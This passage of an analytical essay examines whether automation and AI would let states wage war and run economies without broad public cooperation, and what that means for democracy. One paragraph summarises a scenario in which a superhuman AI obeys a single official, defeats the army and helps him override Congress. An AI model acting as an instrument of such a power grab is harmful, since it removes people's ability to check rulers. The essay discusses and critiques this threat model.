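The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-developed case that breakthroughs and chips won't be enough. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that technological leadership depends less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy. His historical examples are Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. In *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), a Good Authority interview about the book, he applies the argument to the rivalry between the United States and China.

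*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the argument to the military. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work best once people redesign other things around them. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor, and gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. Militaries went through the same slow process. Engineers had a practical dynamo in 1871 and a steam turbine generator in 1884, but electricity took decades to spread through military radio, searchlights, submarines and the control of guns.

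Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but without a strong electrical industry, its military could not keep up with Britain's as electricity spread through the armed forces. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a narrower technology, to check whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new weapons. Comparing two countries' use of electricity can't establish a general law, but the explanation is plausible because a military that wants to use electricity throughout its forces needs widespread civilian engineers, suppliers and repair shops.

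If AI spreads in the same way, a great power will need millions of people who can apply it, and it can't train them quickly. In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to do this, because its computer scientists were more likely to work throughout the economy.

But this argument may fail because AI, unlike electricity, can teach its users, write the software they need and do some of the engineering itself. Binder compares the spread of advanced AI to the arrival of skilled workers, who require much less reorganization than a new machine does. So far both descriptions fit some of the evidence. AI spread through software work within a few years, but more slowly through hospitals, armies and factories. The broad skills Ding has in mind are also those of engineers and technicians rather than of the whole population, and the Soviet Union trained enormous numbers of engineers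 without giving them any say in government.

For war, slow adoption matters most in factories. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, yet more than sixty years later American factories had only about 300 robots for every 10,000 workers. American manufacturing output in 2025 was still below its 2007 level. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. If countries win by spreading technology through their industry, as Ding's theory holds, there is some reason to expect China to do better in physical production than he suggests.

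Ruitenberg reports that all European members of NATO have raised defence spending, but none has reorganized its economy for war. Ukraine did reorganize, and by January 2026 it had the capacity to make more than eight million first-person-view drones a year. Lacey treats a similar figure as actual production and argues that the United States, with an economy 125 times as large, could make hundreds of millions. Oren notes that the official figure is for capacity, not confirmed output. Ukraine also had many willing workers and could buy Chinese parts, whereas American factories would have to find motors and batteries elsewhere in a war with China.

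Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that even if superintelligent AI designed a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing industry. They also note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. Their claim that chips could replace population as the basis of power therefore applies mainly after a state has used its compute to build factories.

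Relying on compute could also make a state easier to cripple. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage would be fairly easy. If they are right, a government that had replaced its planners, mechanics and factory workers with AI could lose all of that labour overnight. Human workers are harder to disable because they are spread across the country and many can keep working when the network is down. A cautious government might keep people in important jobs for this reason alone, even if machines were cheaper.

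### Local consent to data centres

Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, which has given ordinary Americans a new kind of leverage over AI. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about 130 billion dollars, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The number of opposition groups doubled to 833, across 49 states, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026).

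The opposition has reached state governments too. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposed statewide bans or pauses in 14 states. A Maine bill that would have imposed the country's first such ban failed by one vote in the House. New York has since introduced a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) includes the moratorium in its collection of restrictions and describes governments acting before developers have proposed a project.

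These figures probably overstate how much building the opposition has stopped. They combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth 68 billion dollars in the second quarter. One quarter is too short to tell whether the opposition was weakening or developers had learned to avoid hostile places. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* describes developers fighting back and winning some of their cases.

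Residents who block a data centre withhold something the builders need, as landowners did when they resisted a king's tax. But their leverage comes from property law, planning rules and the vote, not their work. A government that treated AI as a military emergency could override local rules, build on army bases or pay an ally to host the machines. Residents also lose most of their leverage once the data centre is running, because its operator no longer needs their permission and employs few of them. They would have to get any lasting concession, such as a share of the revenue or a legal right to cut the power, before construction began.

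Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a government that gives people money can later stop paying. For more permanent leverage, they suggest also giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's compute. Only that citizen could switch on that compute or lease it to others, so citizens could withhold computing power much as workers can now withhold labour.

The keys' effectiveness would depend on the share of compute they controlled. One chip is a near-perfect substitute for another, so if citizens controlled 20 percent of the country's compute and all withheld it, the state would lose roughly 20 percent. The government could also build new data centres without keys, which would shrink the citizens' share. If the economy and its compute doubled every year, a 20 percent share would fall to 2.5 percent within three years if all the new chips went to the state. The keys would protect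 people only if the law also covered future chips and someone could check that the government obeyed it.

### Now, partial automation, and an economy that builds robots

At the end of 2026, no great power could win a long war without broad public cooperation. Too much of the work in factories, transport and repair still needs people, and σ there is probably well below 1. But if a war between great powers ended within weeks, the public's cooperation would matter mainly for what workers and taxpayers had supplied beforehand. The United States carried out its 13,000 strikes on Iran this way, with a volunteer force and weapons it had already built, and most Americans did not have to do anything.

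Partial automation would probably raise demand for some workers. Binder expects that if AI capable of all cognitive work arrived tomorrow, investors would rush to build robots and automated factories, and factory employment might rise while the boom lasted. Even then, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricians, machinists and construction workers could hold up a national programme by stopping work, as Ukraine's infantry can hold up an army. Office workers would have much less leverage, since AI would already be doing most of their jobs.

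AI could also weaken the electricians' position without automating their work. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes an early phase in which AI directs human workers. Someone with a headset and a few weeks' training might wire a building while an AI told them where each cable went. The state would still need a lot of workers, but it could replace a striking electrician with almost anyone. Workers would then have to refuse to work in very large numbers to have any effect, which is much harder to organize than a strike by a single trade. A populous country would still have an advantage at this stage because it would have more workers for the AI to direct.

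The third situation is an economy whose robots can mine, build power stations, make chips and assemble more robots. Davidson and MacAskill place these self-copying machines after the phase of AI-directed labour, and they discuss whether a leading country could then outgrow the rest of the world combined. Such a state would lose very little if the public refused to work. It would still depend on whoever controlled the AI, perhaps a few hundred officials and engineers. It would also remain vulnerable to sabotage and nuclear weapons, but neither gives its own citizens any leverage.

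To reach this point, a government would only need to automate the full chain from ore and electricity to finished weapons, and keep enough loyal soldiers or machines to use them. Babysitters, singers and most doctors don't affect how many missiles a country can produce, and Binder makes the same point about industrial growth in general. A country could therefore have full employment and busy shops after its people had stopped being necessary for war, and its rulers might see the change before most citizens did.

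## What rivalry rewards once people are optional

A government that could win its wars without most of its people would still have to decide how to treat them, and competition with other states would influence that decision. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, gives the example of early territorial states standardizing weights and measures, which helped their economies and went along with a greater capacity to wage war. Competition favours votes, schools and fair courts only as long as they make a state stronger.

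Technology partly determines which arrangements make a state stronger, and so which ones rivalry rewards. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., 2024). Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so only a small, rich elite of chariot-riding warriors had them, and these warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. Once smiths had learned to work it, massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues quote the conclusion of *Anarchy as Architect* that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

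States rarely conquer each other now, so selection through defeat alone would be slow. But governments also copy their rivals because they fear what might happen if they don't. In *Technological change and the international system*, Milner and Solstad found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Governments also tended to promote it when they worried about growing competition. A government might therefore automate its army and industry without having lost a war.

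### Do democracies win more wars?

If rivalry used to favour inclusion, states that shared power with their people should have won more of their wars. Lake (1992) found in *Powerful Pacifists* that, on a simple count, democracies were more likely to win wars against autocracies. He argues that all rulers try to enrich themselves at their society's expense, but citizens of a democracy can stop them more easily. Autocrats therefore gain more from conquest and start more wars, while democracies waste less of their wealth and have more to spend on defence.

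Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated the count for wars since 1815, leaving out draws. Democracies won 23 of 28, or 82 percent. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam had used a broader test, counting how often the more democratic side won, even if neither side was a full democracy. By Desch's count, that side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71 percent. If every war had been a coin toss, a record that good would come up about once in 400 tries.

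Desch nevertheless thinks the type of government hardly matters. Lake's method treats the Second World War as a single victory for the democracies, but Desch separates Germany's 1940 campaign from the later war in Europe. In 1940 Germany crushed France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands with slightly fewer troops than they had and about four-fifths of their steel output and population. In the later war, the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, did most of the fighting against Germany. In other wars, the democracy was much stronger than its opponent or cared far more about the result. Desch cites a finding that the stronger side won nearly 71 percent of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, about the same share as the more democratic side. The 28 cases also aren't separate tests, since Israel alone accounts for four of the democratic wins.

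Choosing wars carefully may also explain part of the record. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has good reason to start only wars that look easy to win. In that case, voters make a government more cautious without necessarily improving its army.

Biddle and Long (2004) found in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* that skilled people, good relations between civilian leaders and officers, and a Western cultural background largely accounted for democracies' military success. They point out that this could support or weaken the theory, depending on whether democracy itself produces some of these traits. Armies from richer economies also regularly fought better than their poorer opponents, according to a study of several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987.

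The evidence that war rewarded democracy itself is therefore rather weak. There is stronger evidence that it rewarded wealth and skill, which until now have required a large, educated workforce. If software could supply the skill and robots could produce the wealth, a state might have both without such a workforce.

### Armies drawn from people the state mistreats

The political scientist Jason Lyall studied whether people fight badly for a state that has mistreated them, which is closer to the bellicist claim. For his book *Divided Armies* (2020), 134 coders collected data on conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battle deaths, including civil and colonial wars. The dataset has 825 entries, each for one side in one war.

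In EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, an interview by a research network, Lyall says that the average army contained five ethnic groups. He measured inequality within each army like this:

$$\text{military inequality} = \sum_i p_i\,t_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is a group's share of the army, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is how the state treated that group before the war, scored 0 for full inclusion, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. If 50 percent of the soldiers come from a fully included group, 30 percent from a group that faced discrimination and 20 percent from a violently repressed group, the army's score is (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.35.

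According to the review of the results in *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), more unequal armies were more likely to lose more soldiers than they killed, to suffer mass desertion and defection, and to place units behind the lines to shoot their own men. In Sudan, one of Lyall's cases, the religious leader known as the Mahdi united the tribes against Egyptian rule in the 1880s, and his army's inequality score was 0.01. After he died in 1885, his successor relied on his own tribe and used violence against others. By 1896 the score had risen to 0.67, and when a British-led force invaded, soldiers from the mistreated groups deserted in large numbers.

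Kristen Harkness, one of the reviewers, complicates this comparison by noting that the Mahdi had fought mostly Egyptians, while his successor also faced 8,200 well-equipped British troops. Even the Mahdi's united army did badly the few times it met British regulars. Treating people fairly also doesn't guarantee that an army performs well. Among armies in the lowest band of inequality, 119, about a quarter, lost more men than they killed, and 99 suffered mass desertion. France lost to Germany in 1940 despite a slightly better inequality score (0.04 against 0.075). Alexander Downes, another reviewer, suggests that rulers may exclude ethnic groups because they fear them, so a ruler's insecurity could cause both the exclusion and the army's poor performance.

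Lyall's result is still the best evidence that mistreating people made armies fight worse, partly because it covers so many armies. But it concerns persecution and is little evidence about votes. Morocco's army scored almost zero on his inequality measure in 1859, when a sultan ruled the country, and a later test on 627 of Lyall's cases found only limited evidence that economic inequality did similar harm. Excluded groups also sometimes fought in return for very little. Ethiopia's government promised them a better deal during its war with Eritrea from 1998 to 2000, and Stalin encouraged similar hopes among Central Asians. Both got more recruits, although neither promise was credible. In the First World War, by contrast, concessions did not win over nationalist leaders in Austria-Hungary, who expected the state to take them back after the war.

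Some rulers have preferred defeat to including more of their people. The Union enrolled nearly 180,000 Black soldiers in the American Civil War. The Confederacy, which needed men far more, refused to arm enslaved people until the last weeks because doing so would have undermined slavery. It lost, as we would expect if rivalry selects against such states, but only after four years of very bloody war.

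Lyall's formula also implies that machines could let a state persecute its people without weakening its army. Suppose a state violently represses 80 percent of its people. If it needs a mass army with the same mix as its population, the army scores 0.8 and will probably fall apart. If machines do most of the fighting, the state can recruit the few soldiers it needs from the favoured 20 percent. Its army then scores 0, even though the state still represses the other 80 percent as badly as before.

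### Why automation might favour exclusion

The best-known version of this worry hardly depends on rivalry between states. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) notes that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and became common only in the last two hundred. Drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson, he suggests that industrialization made elites less afraid of democracy, because voters can divide up an estate, but splitting up a car factory would ruin it, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialization also made refusing reform riskier for elites, because workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could disrupt long supply chains.

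Garfinkel argues that full automation would reverse both changes. If machines did the work and the policing, elites would have less to fear from strikes and riots. But voters would be a greater threat to them, because most people would depend on welfare and could demand a much larger share of wealth that owners had visibly not worked for. He gave about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live under democracy a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader fairly objected that Garfinkel had shown that some two-century trends reverse but not how many do, so his extrapolation from past trends is weaker than his economic argument.

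Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on competition between states. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic growth or regulation may fall behind countries that hand more of these tasks to AI. This can happen without anyone wanting to exclude the public. A defence minister might automate a command post because a rival has a faster one, and a finance minister might automate the tax office to save money. Each step leaves the state needing people a little less. David Duvenaud, a co-author, applied the same argument to history in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, saying that democracy came from competitive pressure and not from moral enlightenment.

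Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least power. One country's voters could then choose well and still lose influence over the world they live in.

Drago and Laine focus mainly on investment in people. States build schools, hospitals and fair courts partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Once AI does the work, this spending no longer brings a return, much as in a state that lives on oil. They call this the "intelligence curse" and argue that competition would make it worse. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that let the companies reinvest the money. They propose developing technologies that make people more productive and that many people can own. This would help only if such technologies could compete with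 ones that replace people, which they say is far from certain.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews research on why democracies arose and, separately, why they lasted. Both matter, because losing the original cause of democracy would do little harm if democracies still had an advantage over their rivals. They have seemed to have several. One estimate is that countries become about 20 percent richer per person after democratizing, and democracies have fought well and handled information better. Soviet planners, for example, could never process enough information to run an economy from the centre. von Knebel expects AI to weaken all of these advantages, and thinks the one in handling information is the likeliest to disappear.

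This seems too quick. Soviet planners also had bad information because managers were afraid to report failure. Better computers wouldn't remove that fear, though sensors might make the managers' reports less necessary. Von Knebel also expects autocracies to be less reserved about using autonomous weapons. But so far Ukraine, which has an elected government, has been at least as eager as Russia to put robots on the battlefield.

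### What it would cost to keep sharing the wealth

Some simple arithmetic helps to test Drago and Laine's claim that a generous state would fall behind. Take two rival states with equally large automated industries that double every year if the state reinvests everything, which is roughly Binder's estimate. One state does reinvest everything. The other guarantees its people a fixed amount of goods, equal to a share *s* of its output at the start, and never raises it. After *t* years, its industry as a fraction of its rival's is:

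$$(1-s) + \frac{s}{2^{t}}$$

If *s* is a half, the generous state ends up with half of its rival's industry and stays there. In effect, it is one year behind. But if it gives its people half of its output every year, so that they get richer as it grows, the fraction is:

$$2^{-st}$$

| Years | Industry compared with the rival's if living standards are fixed | Industry compared with the rival's if people always get half |
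|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | 52% | 18% |
| 10 | 50% | 3% |

A promise to keep people at their present standard of living would therefore set the state back once, early on, while a promise to share the growth would handicap it more every year. Real growth would slow as land, energy and minerals ran short, and the generous state could then catch up if it was still independent. Nuclear weapons might protect it in the meantime.

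This supports Drago and Laine if people receive a growing dividend, but much less if they receive a fixed one. It also suggests that the concession most at risk is voters' control over how much they receive. Voters who controlled a rapidly growing economy would probably ask for more than a fixed income, so a government under pressure from a rival would have a strong motive to deny them that control and a weaker one to let them go hungry.

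A capable public might pay for itself by making the state stronger. Suppose that educating everyone costs 5 percent of output and adds 2 percent to military power, which could matter in a close contest. If spending the same 5 percent on machines adds more, competition will favour the machines. To justify the spending on education, people would need to be better than machines at something important, such as noticing when an enemy has fooled the AI. Even then, the state might need only a trained minority.

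A state may also need the public's support to hold out under attack. In both world wars, governments worried that exhausted civilians would stop working, although bombing alone never drove British or German civilians to force a surrender. Exhausted civilians couldn't stop an automated factory, but they could still vote against the war or riot, so a democracy might give in sooner than a dictatorship with automated police. In that case, rivalry would reward governments that could ignore their people's suffering.

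A better reason to keep people capable is that they could take over if data centres were attacked, but people lose skills they don't use. A government would have to pay millions of people to keep practising jobs that machines did better, and it might well cut that budget after a few years without an attack.

### If the leverage passes to companies

In Severini's version, when robots replace soldiers, leverage over the government passes to the people who design, program and maintain the robots, because the government now depends on them. Most of these people work for private companies. He expects competition to reward states that accept this dependence, because states that refuse will have weaker armies and economies.

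Severini takes his examples from recent wars. He writes that during the 2026 war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription tier for controlling unmanned weapons, and that the price of each drone doubled during the fighting. He also cites the refusal of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to let Ukraine use the company's Starlink satellite service in Crimean waters. His third example is the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War over the use of AI in autonomous weapons, which led to sanctions and then a legal fight. By his account, American forces still used Anthropic's model Claude in their strikes on Iran.

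These examples suggest that companies can raise their price and sometimes refuse a use of their product, but they have less leverage when a competitor can do the same work. In another of Severini's cases, Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over, and a contract worth 70 million dollars grew into a programme worth 1.5 billion. A company with no competent competitor would have far more leverage, which gives governments a reason to keep several suppliers.

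Severini thinks that a government can't solve the problem by nationalizing a company, because it needs the staff to keep inventing and they could leave. This is persuasive in peacetime, but in a major war the government could restrict where they worked, and many might stay out of patriotism. American law already lets the government put its defence orders ahead of a company's other orders.

For ordinary people, what the companies would ask for matters most. Severini mentions higher prices and ownership of software and data. Medieval merchants who lent money to kings likewise bargained mostly for themselves. Google's employees and Anthropic did try to limit how the state used force, so companies can sometimes act as a check on the state. But the public would rely on the consciences of a few thousand well-paid specialists whom it doesn't choose and can't dismiss.

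### Voters without military leverage

People in today's democracies would already have some protection. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, describes a "protective belt" around democracy made up of civil society, the rule of law and established political parties. None of these requires voters to be useful as soldiers, and rich democracies kept them after ending the draft. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

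This is encouraging, but oil democracies still needed most of their people as workers. Institutions also protect democracy better at some times than at others. Von Knebel cites research that counted 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s, a period of declining resilience. It found that only a fifth of democracies recovered once they began to slide towards autocracy. Wealth made a slide less likely but did not help to stop one that had begun.

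Institutions also need people to carry out their decisions. A court ruling that a president has broken the law matters because officials and soldiers may refuse to follow a president who ignores it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, another online essay, describes an extreme case. The Pentagon's research agency builds an AI far more capable than any person, and the official in charge of training it decides to seize power. The AI defeats the army the president sends, and the official ignores a law passed by Congress. The scenario relies on the strong assumption that an AI can beat an army and will obey one person. A weaker AI could cause a similar problem if it ran enough of the police and the army that people's refusals made little difference. Voters would then do better to settle who may command these machines while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders.

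A state could also keep its people's rights because its leaders and citizens believe in them. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas, along with wealth, were reasons states came to treat people better. But they think incentives outweigh beliefs in the long run, and cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and that industrial societies became freer. Morris's long run lasts thousands of years, and Garfinkel's forecast extends a thousand years ahead, so we can't tell from either whether a democracy that no longer needed its people would last twenty years or three hundred. Just as the Confederacy put its beliefs about race ahead of winning the war, a democracy could put its beliefs about equality ahead of growing as fast as possible, especially if nuclear weapons made falling behind less dangerous.

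### When fewer soldiers die

Voters' dislike of casualties has also restrained governments. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. By that rule, a war with 100 American casualties would have about 30 points more support than one with 10,000. Later research on the Iraq war suggests that people tolerate more casualties if they expect to win, so the rule is only a rough guide. Still, leaders have an obvious reason to prefer losing robots to losing soldiers. Severini expects wars without casualties at home to become routine and to drag on, because the public hardly notices them.

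This would weaken one of the better explanations for the democracies' record. Von Knebel reports that Biddle and Long attribute democracies' careful choice of wars to open debate and leaders' fear of losing office. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for a failed war if nobody they know has died in it. They might still object to the cost or to the deaths of foreigners, but those objections have seldom ended a war by themselves.

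Machines can also make it easier to avoid a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If Iran had killed an American crew, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

We don't know which effect is larger. If governments do start more wars, every state will face a greater external threat. Such a threat could improve people's bargaining position in the age of mass armies, but with automated forces it would mainly push governments to build more machines.

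### If one state wins, or all of them agree

Drago and Laine doubt that abundance would be enough to end rivalry between states. States that could produce almost anything might have less to fight over, but they argue that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that tensions between states have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever.

One state or company could instead gain such a lead in AI that nobody could resist it. No rival would then force it to automate, and Milner and Solstad's findings suggest that it might adopt new technology more slowly. Nor would any rival give it a reason to keep its people healthy, skilled or loyal. How people fared would depend on who was in charge, then and later. Drago and Laine think this outcome is less likely than a world with several AI powers but extremely dangerous, because people would have no recourse against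 a corrupt ruler.

We shouldn't expect a ruler without rivals to leave people alone, either. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* presents a model in which leaders take as many resources as they can, however much outside competition they face. If that is right, a ruler would still want to take resources from the population after rivalry ended, even with one less reason to do so.

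Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that a single world authority will inevitably form, because war keeps getting more destructive and because people and groups struggle for recognition. Even if he is right, how it forms would matter a great deal, because governments that still needed their people might write those people's rights into the founding agreement, while a conqueror with a machine army would not need to.

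States could also remain independent and agree to limit automation. Kulveit and colleagues think attempts to restrain AI's influence will depend on international coordination, because any country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Each government would gain by cheating, and inspectors would struggle to count AI systems that a rival can copy in minutes.

The two rival states might find it easier to agree on how much of their output to give their people. If both gave half, neither would fall behind the other. It is also easier for foreigners to observe how people live than to inspect software, though a state that cheated for two or three years could still gain a large lead. Such an agreement would protect people's incomes but would not make people any more necessary. Drago and Laine hope that AI will eventually make it easier for states to cooperate, but they expect it to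 replace people's work first.
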